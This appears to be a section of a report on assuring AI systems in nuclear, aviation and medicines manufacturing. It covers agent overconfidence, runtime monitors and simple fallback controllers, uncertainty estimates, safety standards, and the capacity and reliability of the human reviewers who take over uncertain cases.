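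### Confidence in long tasks

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Even a small chance of error at each step adds up over the task. If each of 20 steps has a 97% chance of success and any failure spoils the result, the whole task has only a 54% chance of success.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) measured overconfidence in AI agents on 100 difficult programming tasks. After agents finished the tasks, other agents reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

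| Model family | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini | 77% | 22% |
| Claude | 61% | 27% |

Before starting, Gemini estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, which leaves almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. When the reviewers were prompted to be adversarial, the share of failed tasks to which they gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. That is still too high for an operator who wants to check only the doubtful results.

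Agents also detect failure late. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), their average confidence was 77% halfway through long tasks and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. The calibration errors at those two points, 46 and 34 percentage points, equal the gaps between average confidence and the success rate, so confidence must have been too high at essentially every level. A fixed correction such as temperature scaling could lower the average, but it would not change which tasks had the lowest confidence.

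Two other approaches use more information. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates an agent's chance of success from the whole run, including how uncertain the model was in its early steps and how its confidence changed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) says most earlier calibration training covered single answers, and trains agents on whether the task eventually succeeded. Both need records of completed tasks with known outcomes, which are hard to collect when each task takes hours or a person has to judge the result.

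### Plant documents, chemistry and air traffic

In November 2024 the utility Pacific Gas and Electric announced that staff at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California would use a generative AI tool from Atomic Canyon to search technical documents. AA-Omniscience is a poor guide to such tools because it tests models that answer from memory. Searching documents before answering reduces hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

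*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests general document-search products and deducts four points for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 80%. Suppose one product answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, while another answers 80 correctly and 2 incorrectly and declines 18. The first scores 50 points and the second 72. For an engineer looking up a maintenance limit, the second is probably the better tool, because searching for the answer to a declined question takes a few minutes, while a wrong limit could damage equipment.

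In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system that used the language model GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions, read equipment manuals and write instructions for laboratory robots. When it used a wrong command for a heating device, it consulted the manual and corrected the code. Chemical analysis then confirmed that the reactions had made the intended products. Neither check relied on the model's confidence, and being able to check its work this way is a large advantage of using language models in a laboratory. Errors can do more harm in manufacturing medicines, where the draft European rules would keep language models out of critical steps.

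A language model may be a poor substitute for such checks. In the 2024 study of ChemCrow, a similar chemistry system, GPT-4 graded answers to chemistry tasks and tended to score fluent ones higher, while human chemists gave more weight to whether the chemistry was right.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tested language-model agents as air traffic controllers in a simulator. Their best configuration resolved all but one of 120 conflicts, with up to four aircraft in each. If those conflicts were a representative sample, the true failure rate could be as high as 3.9%, at 95% confidence. One failure is also too few to tell whether an agent's confidence drops when it is about to make a mistake. Researchers would need dozens of failures to test that, and could probably get them most quickly by simulating harder traffic.

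## How is a system that judges its own reliability assured?

Testing whether an AI system can recognise its own mistakes requires dozens of failures, as does testing a runtime monitor that checks the system during use. A monitor can make a model much safer, but only if it works when the model is wrong.

### Errors that get past the monitor

Suppose a model is wrong in 1 case out of 100, and its monitor misses 1 in 100 of those errors. The rate of undetected errors is then

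0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that the model and the monitor tend to fail on the same inputs, perhaps because fog hides an obstacle from both. If the monitor misses half of the model's errors, 1 output in 200 is wrong without any warning, which is 50 times as many.

| Share of the model's errors that the monitor misses | Undetected errors |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 5,000 |
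| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Developers have to test a monitor on errors the model actually makes. A monitor that catches 99% of artificially corrupted images may catch far fewer of the clear, ordinary-looking images that the model gets wrong.

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of errors, developers need to test it on 299 errors and it must catch them all. A model that is wrong once in 100 cases makes that many errors in about 30,000 cases. But 30,000 cases without an undetected error would also show directly that the model and monitor together let through fewer than 1 error in 10,000 cases, so adding a monitor doesn't by itself reduce the amount of random testing. It helps if developers can collect errors faster, for example by simulating difficult cases, or if the monitor is simple enough for engineers to establish its reliability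 in another way. EASA similarly asks developers who duplicate a function to make it more reliable to confirm that the errors of the supposedly independent versions are uncorrelated.

Monitors raise false alarms too. If this one rejected 5% of correct outputs, in 10,000 cases it would stop 99 wrong outputs and 495 right ones. A fallback would have to take over in 6% of cases, and five out of six of those takeovers would be unnecessary.

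### What a monitor can watch

Adelard divides monitors into three kinds in its March 2026 report for the UK nuclear regulator.

| Monitor | What it checks | Why it may fail | Possible recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the inputs and surroundings are within the operational design domain | The domain may be hard to define, especially for images | Restore the conditions, or stop using the model |
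| Health | Whether the model's internal state suggests uncertainty | It depends on the model and can share its errors | Withhold the output |
| Behaviour | Whether the output stays within limits known to be safe | A wrong output can be within the limits | Block or cap the output, or move to a safe state |

An environment monitor is easy to build for a few sensor readings, because software can compare each one with a minimum and a maximum. Checking whether a photograph has suitable lighting is much harder. Adelard suggests defining a narrower domain that software can check, or changing the surroundings, such as by adding lamps and a light meter. The strictest approach would allow only inputs that engineers have already tested, but the model could then no longer generalise to new cases, which is one of the main reasons for using it.

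Detectors of out-of-distribution inputs also depend on the training data matching what the model will receive in service, and some make the model less accurate. Adelard advises operators not to rely heavily on these detectors and to work out in the hazard analysis what would happen if an unfamiliar input went undetected.

A health monitor might judge a model's reliability by a confidence value that developers trained the model to produce, the strength of the model's output signal, or how much the answer changes when the input changes slightly. Nearly all such measures are part of the model or depend on its outputs, so a gap in the training data can distort both the answer and the confidence in it.

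A behaviour monitor checks that an AI system stays within set limits, so it doesn't need to know the right answer. For example, an interlock can stop an AI controller from opening a cooling valve too far, and a virtual fence can keep a robot out of part of a site. Conventional software can usually enforce such limits. However, if the valve may be anywhere between 40% and 60% open, a command of 45% will pass even when the plant needs 58%. Engineers therefore have to show that every setting in the range is safe in all the conditions the controller will run in. Narrower limits make this easier to show but restrict what the AI can do.

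After any of these monitors raises an alarm, something else has to take over or the system has to reach a safe state. Adelard expects that a person will usually take over, because engineers would normally have used conventional software from the start if it could do the job.

Engineers can check some outputs before using them. An AI might propose a component design, which they test with conventional modelling, or a sequence of robot movements, which they run in a simulator. A high failure rate is acceptable if the check is reliable. If only one design in 50 is good, the engineers discard the other 49, much as a drug laboratory discards inactive molecules.

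### A domain monitor in flight

The German Aerospace Center has tested an environment monitor on a drone. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that looks for people on the landing pad of a future air taxi. In October 2022 the team made twelve flights over an airfield, with mannequins standing in for people.

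The network's domain covered altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, inside a marked area. The monitor checked these conditions with position and motion sensors instead of the camera, so a bad image could not affect these checks. Some flights were deliberately flown outside the domain, for example at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

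The flights produced 6,993 images. The researchers labelled 587 of them, chosen at random, which contained 684 mannequins.

| | All labelled images | Images inside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mannequins that the network found | 51% | 87% |
| Share of detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many misses the monitor would have flagged. The network found 87% of the mannequins inside the domain but only 51% overall, so at most 59% of the mannequins can have been inside it. Misses inside the domain were therefore at most 13% of that 59%, or about 8% of all mannequins. Since the network missed 49% of all mannequins, at least five out of six misses were in images that the monitor would have rejected.

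That result depends on how often the drone left the domain. In normal service, perhaps 99% of images would be inside it. The network would still miss 13% of people under these approved conditions, so even if it missed everyone in the remaining 1% of images, the monitor would flag only about 7% of all misses. Examining up to 15 images a second gives the network more chances to find each person, but someone who blends into the background in one image will probably do so in the next.

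The researchers also measured the brightness, colour saturation, complexity and number of edges in each image. On the last flight they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a fault. The first three measures hardly changed, but no blurred image scored above 0.01 for edges and no other image scored below 0.1. A limit anywhere between those values would have separated the two groups. This is promising for severe blur, but a few raindrops or a slightly dirty lens might change the score much less and still make the network miss people.

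Torens and colleagues did not run the monitor and the network on independent hardware, which an approved system would probably require. They also did not connect the monitor to the autopilot. The flights therefore tested whether the monitor could detect bad conditions, but not whether its warnings would stop a landing in time.

### Is a confidence score a probability?

The sources disagree most about health monitors. Adelard warns that any confidence value is at best an approximation, which nobody should interpret as a probability or use to calculate reliability.

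EASA is more willing to use such values. Its 2024 concept paper says that a model's uncertainty estimates may feed monitors that contribute to the safety case. The paper's objectives include having the system indicate its confidence in its outputs and monitor whether that confidence stays within a specified level.

The draft European rules for making medicines, *Annex 22*, are closer to EASA's position. Under this text from PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, manufacturers should log a confidence score for each prediction during testing, where applicable, and set a suitable threshold. If a score is very low, they should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of an answer.

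All three positions are compatible if the score is used only as a switch. Suppose a model makes 300 errors in 30,000 test cases, and its confidence is below 0.9 in 240 of them. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would miss the other 60 errors, or 20%, which leaves one undetected error in 500 cases. The safety calculation uses the 20% measured in testing, not the 0.9 threshold, which could be any number on any scale. Adelard's warning doesn't rule out this calculation, although its concern about shared errors still applies.

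The conflict is real when people use the score's value. A controller who sees "95%" on a screen will assume the answer has a 95% chance of being right. The formula for deciding when to act on a prediction also needs a real probability. Adelard's rule would allow neither use. A designer could instead display a few confidence bands, each with a measured error rate, such as one wrong answer in 1,000 tests.

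Adelard's rule seems right for reactors, where serious faults are too rare for anyone to check whether the stated probabilities match what happens. It may be stricter than necessary where results arrive quickly, as with landing times at a busy airport. Even there, high confidence is hard to verify, because about 30,000 predictions made with 99.99% confidence would all have to be correct to show that such predictions are wrong less than once in 10,000 cases.

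Annex 22 does not define "very low" or require that scores match actual frequencies. Its "undecided" option also makes it easy for a manufacturer to raise a model's apparent accuracy by having it answer fewer cases. The manufacturer should therefore limit undecided cases as well as errors. The draft also requires manufacturers to approve the test plan and its pass criteria in advance, and to keep the test data away from the people who develop the model. These rules would help prevent developers from choosing the threshold that happened to work best on the test.

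According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the European Medicines Agency is reassessing the draft's exclusion of generative AI from critical work and scheduled a workshop on the subject for 30 June and 1 July 2026. If the agency allows language models, the rule on confidence scores will be harder to apply because the models' stated confidence is often far too high.

A threshold that worked in testing can also stop working in service. EASA wants developers to set target values in advance and record operating data to check whether their original assumptions still hold. PIC/S asks manufacturers to check regularly for changes in the input data and the model's performance. These checks matter as much for the monitor as for the model, because a new camera or supplier could change the share of errors the monitor catches.

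### A simple fallback behind a complex model

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, a design for safely using software that engineers cannot fully verify. It pairs a complex, high-performing controller with a simple, verified one. A monitor tracks the state of the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state in which that controller could no longer keep it safe. This protects the machine even when the complex controller is wrong for a reason nobody foresaw.

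ASTM F3269-21, a standard practice for aircraft, uses the same arrangement. A safety monitor checks the complex function's outputs, and a switch passes control to a recovery function if they cross a preset limit. The limit has to leave enough time for recovery. If a temperature can rise by 2 degrees a second, and detecting the problem and switching over take five seconds, the limit must be at least 10 degrees below the dangerous level.

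Suppose a neural network creates a dangerous condition once in 1,000 flight hours. If the monitor misses one such condition in 10,000, and the recovery function fails once in 10,000 times, the rate of dangerous failures is about

0.001 × (0.0001 + 0.0001) = 0.0000002

or 2 in 10 million flight hours. That is close to the aviation limit for a hazardous failure, even though the network is nowhere near it. But if the monitor missed 10% of the dangerous conditions, the rate would rise to about one in 10,000 hours, or 500 times as high.

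The design therefore moves most of the assurance work to the monitor and the fallback. This is a large advantage when both are conventional programs with a few measured inputs, but a much smaller one when the monitor has to interpret images and so may need its own neural network. Adelard accepts that some AI behaviour is so complex that only another AI system could monitor it.

Torens and colleagues describe several gaps in the ASTM standard. It gives only general guidance on where to set the limits and leaves developers to decide when and how to switch. It also lacks guidance on how the design fits into aviation's usual process for assigning assurance levels. Most published applications monitor a controller's outputs, and few check whether its inputs are suitable.

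Developers also have to decide whether the AI may resume work after a recovery. If it may not, one unusual image could disable it for the rest of a flight, but allowing it to resume could make the system switch back and forth every few seconds when conditions are near the limit. One solution is to return control only after conditions have stayed well inside the limit for some time, such as a minute.

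EASA likewise suggests monitoring the AI's output and, if necessary, disabling the AI and switching to a traditional backup system. Developers may need this extra protection when they cannot fully explain a model or complete all the steps of learning assurance. EASA does not accept the protection as a substitute for a proper safety assessment, and it may have to be independent of the AI.

A good fallback is easier to find for some tasks than for others. A drone can hover or hand control to a remote pilot, but an air traffic system needs a fallback that can do at least a basic version of the same job, such as the more cautious calculation in EUROCONTROL's spacing tool.

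### Uncertainty wrappers

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering developed the uncertainty wrapper, which estimates a model's reliability without using the model's own confidence. It groups test cases by conditions that could affect the model, such as rain or darkness, and calculates a cautious upper limit on the error rate in each group.

For instance, a model might make 5 errors in 1,000 daylight cases and 5 in 100 night-time cases. The measured error rates are 0.5% and 5%, but the upper limits at 95% confidence are about 1% and 10%. In service, the wrapper would give every night-time output an uncertainty of 10%. Part of that figure comes from having so little night-time data.

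A second part of the wrapper estimates the chance that the model is outside its domain, for which it could use a statistical distance like the one that Farhad and colleagues measured. If that chance is 2% for a daylight case, the combined uncertainty is

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 3%

The 1% comes from counting errors, so it is easier to defend than a raw confidence score. The 2% is less certain, because developers rarely know how often unfamiliar conditions will occur. The wrapper also assigns the same uncertainty to every case in a group. If it doesn't record whether the camera lens is dirty, daylight images from clean and dirty lenses will get the same uncertainty.

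### Standards and safety cases

DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification published in 2024, covers how to quantify uncertainty in machine learning. It gives developers and customers common terms and guidance on choosing and checking a method. A DIN SPEC does not require the full consensus needed for a German national standard, and following one does not amount to a regulator's approval.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) deals with AI in safety systems more generally. It classifies an application in two ways. One is the role of the AI, which may make decisions within a safety function, help engineers develop the system, or have no influence on safety at all. The other is how well existing safety standards can cover the technology:

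- Class I: existing standards are sufficient.
- Class II: existing standards are not sufficient, but developers can identify other methods that give the necessary assurance.
- Class III: no known set of methods is sufficient.

A small network with five measured inputs might be in class II if engineers can prove its most important properties and limit its outputs. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also discusses conventional supervision of an AI component and switching to a backup. As a technical report, it sets no requirements that a company could be certified against. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification intended to provide them.

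Safety-case methods help developers organise all this evidence. The University of York published one called AMLAS in 2021, which has six stages. For a network that detects pump faults, they could work as follows:

1. Define the network's task and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the safety needs into measurable requirements, such as missing at most one seal failure in 1,000.
3. Show that the data cover every relevant fault and operating condition.
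4. Explain how the developers trained the network and why they chose that design.
5. Test the finished network on separate data.
6. Show that the plant remains safe with the network installed, including when its inputs are bad or its output is wrong.

Each stage of AMLAS ends with a written argument that a reviewer can challenge. Evidence about monitors and fallbacks fits most naturally in the last of these arguments. If a developer claims that a monitor catches 99% of the network's errors, a reviewer should ask how many real errors the developer used to measure that figure. AMLAS cannot supply missing evidence, but the written arguments make it easier to notice what is missing.

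### What approved systems have used

The simple fallback has the longest record. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal flight-control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws based on those of the older Boeing 747. Regulators approved the aircraft in 1995, but neither controller was a neural network.

Regulators have also authorised a learned system that refuses unsuitable inputs. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor having to interpret them. It first checks image quality and gives no diagnosis if the images are too poor. In the trial that supported the decision, it produced a result for about 96% of the patients whose images experts had been able to grade. The FDA could judge the system on measured results, including the share of patients who received no diagnosis.

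No published approval in the three sectors covered here seems to rely on a learned model's estimate of its own confidence. EUROCONTROL's case for its climb-rate network relies on a validity check and an older calculation. With Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude tool, the pilot makes the decision. In medicines manufacturing, Annex 22 is still a draft. Until it takes effect, according to the software vendor Scilife, companies have to follow Annex 11, the existing rules on computerised systems.

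## What happens when the model hands a case to a person?

A tool that only gives advice, like the one from Collins Aerospace, leaves the decision to a person. A model that abstains depends on people even more, because someone has to decide the cases it leaves open. Abstention therefore helps only if a person can take the case in time and is more likely than the model to get it right.

### Enough people for an unusual day

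If a model handles 2,000 cases a day and hands over 5% of them, experts have 100 cases to review. At six minutes each, that takes ten hours. Two experts who can each spend six hours a day on reviews will finish with two hours to spare between them.

Then one day many of the inputs are unfamiliar, perhaps because a supplier has changed a material, and the model hands over 30% of them. That is 600 cases, or 60 hours of work. The experts have time for 120 cases, so the other 480 wait. Even if the share returns to 5% the next morning, the experts can clear only 20 old cases a day, so the backlog lasts 24 days. A third expert would cut that to a little over five days, but on normal days the team would have nothing to review for almost half its time. These figures assume that the unusual cases take no longer to review than the usual ones. If they took nine minutes each, the 600 cases would need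 90 hours of work.

A drug laboratory can leave molecules in a queue for 24 days, but a controller with ten minutes to separate two aircraft cannot wait. Queues form even on ordinary days because cases arrive unevenly. If cases reach a single expert at random and vary in length, the average wait is the average time per case multiplied by b / (1 − b), where b is the share of time the expert is busy.

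| Share of time the expert is busy | Average wait, at six minutes a case |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes |
| 95% | 114 minutes |

Keeping the average wait under ten minutes means leaving the expert idle for more than a third of the time. The fallback depends on this idle time, which managers tend to see as waste.

An operator should decide in advance what to do when the queue of cases for human review is full. It can let the model answer more cases itself, which means accepting more errors when the model is least reliable. It can have people review the most dangerous cases first. Or it can reduce the incoming work, as NATS did in 2023 when staff entering flight plans by hand could handle less than a tenth of normal traffic.

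Air traffic researchers are also working on adaptive automation, which Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues describe as a way to manage variable demand while keeping controllers engaged. Such a system could take on more work as controllers get busier. A model that abstains when uncertain may instead hand them more cases when they are busy, since a storm both makes its inputs less familiar and adds to controllers' work.

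### Is the person better at these cases?

The made-up model from earlier makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, 60 of them among the 200 cases where its predictions are most uncertain. If those 200 go to an expert who gets 15% of them wrong, the expert makes 30 errors instead of the model's 60, and the total falls from 100 to 70. If the expert gets 30% wrong, the total is still 100 after 20 hours of expert work.

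The expert's error rate has to be measured on the cases the model hands over. A good record on ordinary cases is weak evidence of accuracy on these, because a blurred image or a noisy signal is often hard for people too.

### Too much trust and too little

A model that is wrong but confident doesn't hand the case over, so the person has to notice the mistake unprompted. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested this with 204 students in a simulated air traffic task. Over three half-hour sessions, the automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts and missed six without warning. It resolved conflicts by itself for half the students, while for the other half it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided what to do.

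Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, but resolved about as many. In that time, two airliners flying straight at each other at cruising speed get about 3 nautical miles closer.

Higher workload also made the students less likely to catch a missed conflict. They rated their workload from 1 to 10 every three minutes, and each point above a student's own average divided the odds of a catch by 1.75. Someone who normally catches 80% would catch about 57% when the workload was two points higher. Overloaded reviewers therefore miss more, which makes the 30% day worse than the hours alone would suggest.

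The students were not controllers, and real tools fail far less often than one time in five. The findings on trust are also mixed. In an earlier experiment by the same group, students reacted more slowly after their trust in the automation rose, but in this one, higher trust went with catching more of its misses. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may help if it reflects an accurate sense of when the automation will fail.

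A wrong prediction can mislead people even when they can see evidence against it. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely patients were to need urgent care. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by over 100%, even when the accompanying data did not support the prediction. A fall of more than 100% presumably means they rated stable patients as more urgent than those in danger.

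Dermatologists in another experiment made the opposite mistake. According to *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, there were 1,384 occasions when a doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and the doctor switched to the right answer in only 139 of them. On another 569 occasions the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 487. The AI's advice corrected 139 answers and spoiled 82, for a net gain of 57. Following it every time would have produced a net gain of 815. That figure depends on how accurate the AI was in this experiment, so it overstates the case for always following the AI, but it shows how much good advice experts can reject.

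*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* follows up experiments in which air traffic controllers received advice they believed came from automation. Some of it was a replay of their own earlier solutions, and they rejected 25% of that. They may have distrusted the source, or they may not solve the same conflict the same way every time. If the second explanation is right, a rejection is weak evidence that the advice was bad.

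### Does it help to show the model's uncertainty?

There is little evidence that showing a model's confidence in each case keeps people from trusting it too much in some cases and too little in others. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three studies on how AI systems communicate certainty, with an average of 151 participants.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interfaces for making decisions with an AI. Showing the AI's confidence level changed users' trust the most, with an average score of 4.5, compared with 3.4 when users gave feedback to the AI. This does not yet show that decisions improved, because people's trust can change in the wrong direction. *AI-supported clinical decision-making* reports better decisions when an AI states its confidence, but both the doctors and the AI were simulated, and the AI's confidence was high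 when it was right and low when it was wrong. A real model that is confidently wrong could make decisions worse.

People may also fail to notice that a tool's reliability is changing. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants did better when the automation was more reliable, but their trust did not follow changes in reliability, even though they received immediate feedback on their performance.

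The European TRUSTY project studied trust with professional controllers. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes a March 2025 trial with 17 expert controllers at the French civil aviation university. In simulation, each controller directed traffic at Toulouse-Blagnac by radio while remotely supervising the small Muret-Lherm aerodrome, using an AI that detected events in the aerodrome's video and audio. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the prototype can also estimate a controller's workload and stress from brain activity and skin conductance, and adjust how much it explains in response.

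The trial's setting is realistic for studying divided attention, since a controller busy at Toulouse has little time to question an alert from Muret. However, ENAC says the trial was meant to study how controllers interact with AI, not to measure their performance. A regulator therefore cannot use it to estimate how many of the AI's mistakes controllers would catch.

### Losing the skill to take over

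People get worse at tasks they rarely do. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA, 2025) warns that controllers could become less proficient at resolving conflicts and making decisions under pressure, the skills they would need if the AI failed. So far, no measured loss of skill supports this warning.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths. In examinations without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain part of the drop.

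Simulator training and regular shifts without the tool can slow the loss of skill. Both take staff time, so any estimate of what the AI saves should include it.

### The warning system at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about three miles short of the runway at Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The crew descended too early on a rainy night while the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service.

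A ground system that compared each aircraft's altitude with the terrain below should have warned controllers that the Boeing 747 was too low. At Guam, the system had produced many alerts about aircraft in no danger, so the FAA had switched it off within 54 nautical miles of the radar. This left it active only in a ring one mile wide over the sea. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (2000), FAA evaluators noted the restriction in 1995, but nobody removed it.

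A simulation after the crash showed that the unrestricted system would have raised an alert 64 seconds before impact. The board considered this enough time for controllers to warn the crew. It mainly blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach, and listed the FAA's restriction as a contributing factor.

The nuisance alerts were a real problem, but the FAA's remedy removed the true alerts along with the false ones. A narrower change, such as adjusting the altitude limits along the normal approach path, might have kept most of the protection.

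Operators of AI monitors will also be tempted to raise the threshold for handing a case to a person, particularly when most handovers are unnecessary. Anyone who wants to raise it should have to state how many more errors the monitor will miss, and get the same approval as for a change to the model.

### What regulators ask of the person

Adelard describes three levels of human oversight in its report for the UK nuclear regulator. A human in command uses an AI that acts only on request. A human in the loop approves all of the AI's decisions, or only the most important ones. A human on the loop supervises the AI and steps in when necessary. Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic option for nuclear uses, with a human in command for more critical applications or the early phase of a new system. It warns that a human in the loop may not suit rapid decisions or large volumes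 of data.

Adelard says these people should be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools, and should challenge the system whenever something looks wrong, even if most challenges find no fault. They will get limited help from the AI, because current systems cannot meaningfully explain their outputs, and a plausible wrong answer may give no sign of being wrong.

Under Draft Annex 22, the proposed European rules for making medicines, a manufacturer that has tested a model less because an operator makes the final decision should monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk and the amount of testing, someone may have to check every output. Without these rules, a company could justify skipping tests of the model by pointing to an operator whose accuracy nobody had measured.

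EASA told Asian and Pacific regulators in 2026 that placing a human in the loop is not enough. It wants that person to have a workable role, with training, clear responsibility, alerts, and a way to override the AI and recover. It suggests that regulators ask whether the role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. For example, a team with time for 120 reviews could do its job on a normal day but not on a day with 600.

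### Can human review hide an unproven model?

People already make imperfect tools safe. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic controllers at work, found that their work is dependable even though their tools are not dependable in all circumstances. Controllers know where each tool tends to go wrong and how to work around it. A person can also draw on knowledge the machine lacks, as Petrov did in 1983, and for many tasks a person is the only fallback.

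Adding a reviewer can make a weak model look acceptable on paper. As with an automated monitor, the result depends on the share of errors the reviewer misses. If a model is wrong in 1 case in 100, a reviewer who catches 90% of its errors lets through 1 error in every 1,000 cases, while one who catches 30% lets through 7. A company that assumes 90% without measuring it has not shown that the system is safe, but it can still blame the reviewer for an accident. Companies also have a commercial reason to rely on reviewers. The programme for the NRC's 2026 conference session *Me, Myself, and AI* lists a talk by a Westinghouse engineer on how a human in the loop "Enables Faster Deployment".

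Controllers have also learned the weak points of their current tools through long use, and those tools fail in fairly stable ways. A neural network that developers retrain every few months may fail in new ways each time.

Better models also make review harder by making errors rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for an object missed 16% of the objects when one image in ten contained one, and 30% when one in 100 did. If reviewers behaved the same way, cutting a model's error rate tenfold, from 10% to 1%, would reduce the errors that get past review only about fivefold, from 1.6% to 0.3% of cases.

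Alternatively, the person can decide first, and the AI can raise an alert if it disagrees. The operator then stays in practice and cannot simply accept the AI's answer. Adelard suggests this order for complex, frequent or monotonous tasks. Suppose an operator makes a yes-or-no decision correctly 98% of the time, the AI 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 decisions they disagree 68 times, and the alerts catch 19 of the operator's 20 mistakes. The other 49 alerts are false, so the operator may start to dismiss alerts.

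Whichever order they work in, the company can measure how well people catch errors by adding known errors to their normal work. Airport security does this by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags. A reviewer who catches 45 of 50 planted errors has a true catch rate between 78% and 97%, at 95% confidence. The safety calculation should use the lower figure, and the company should repeat the test on the busiest days.
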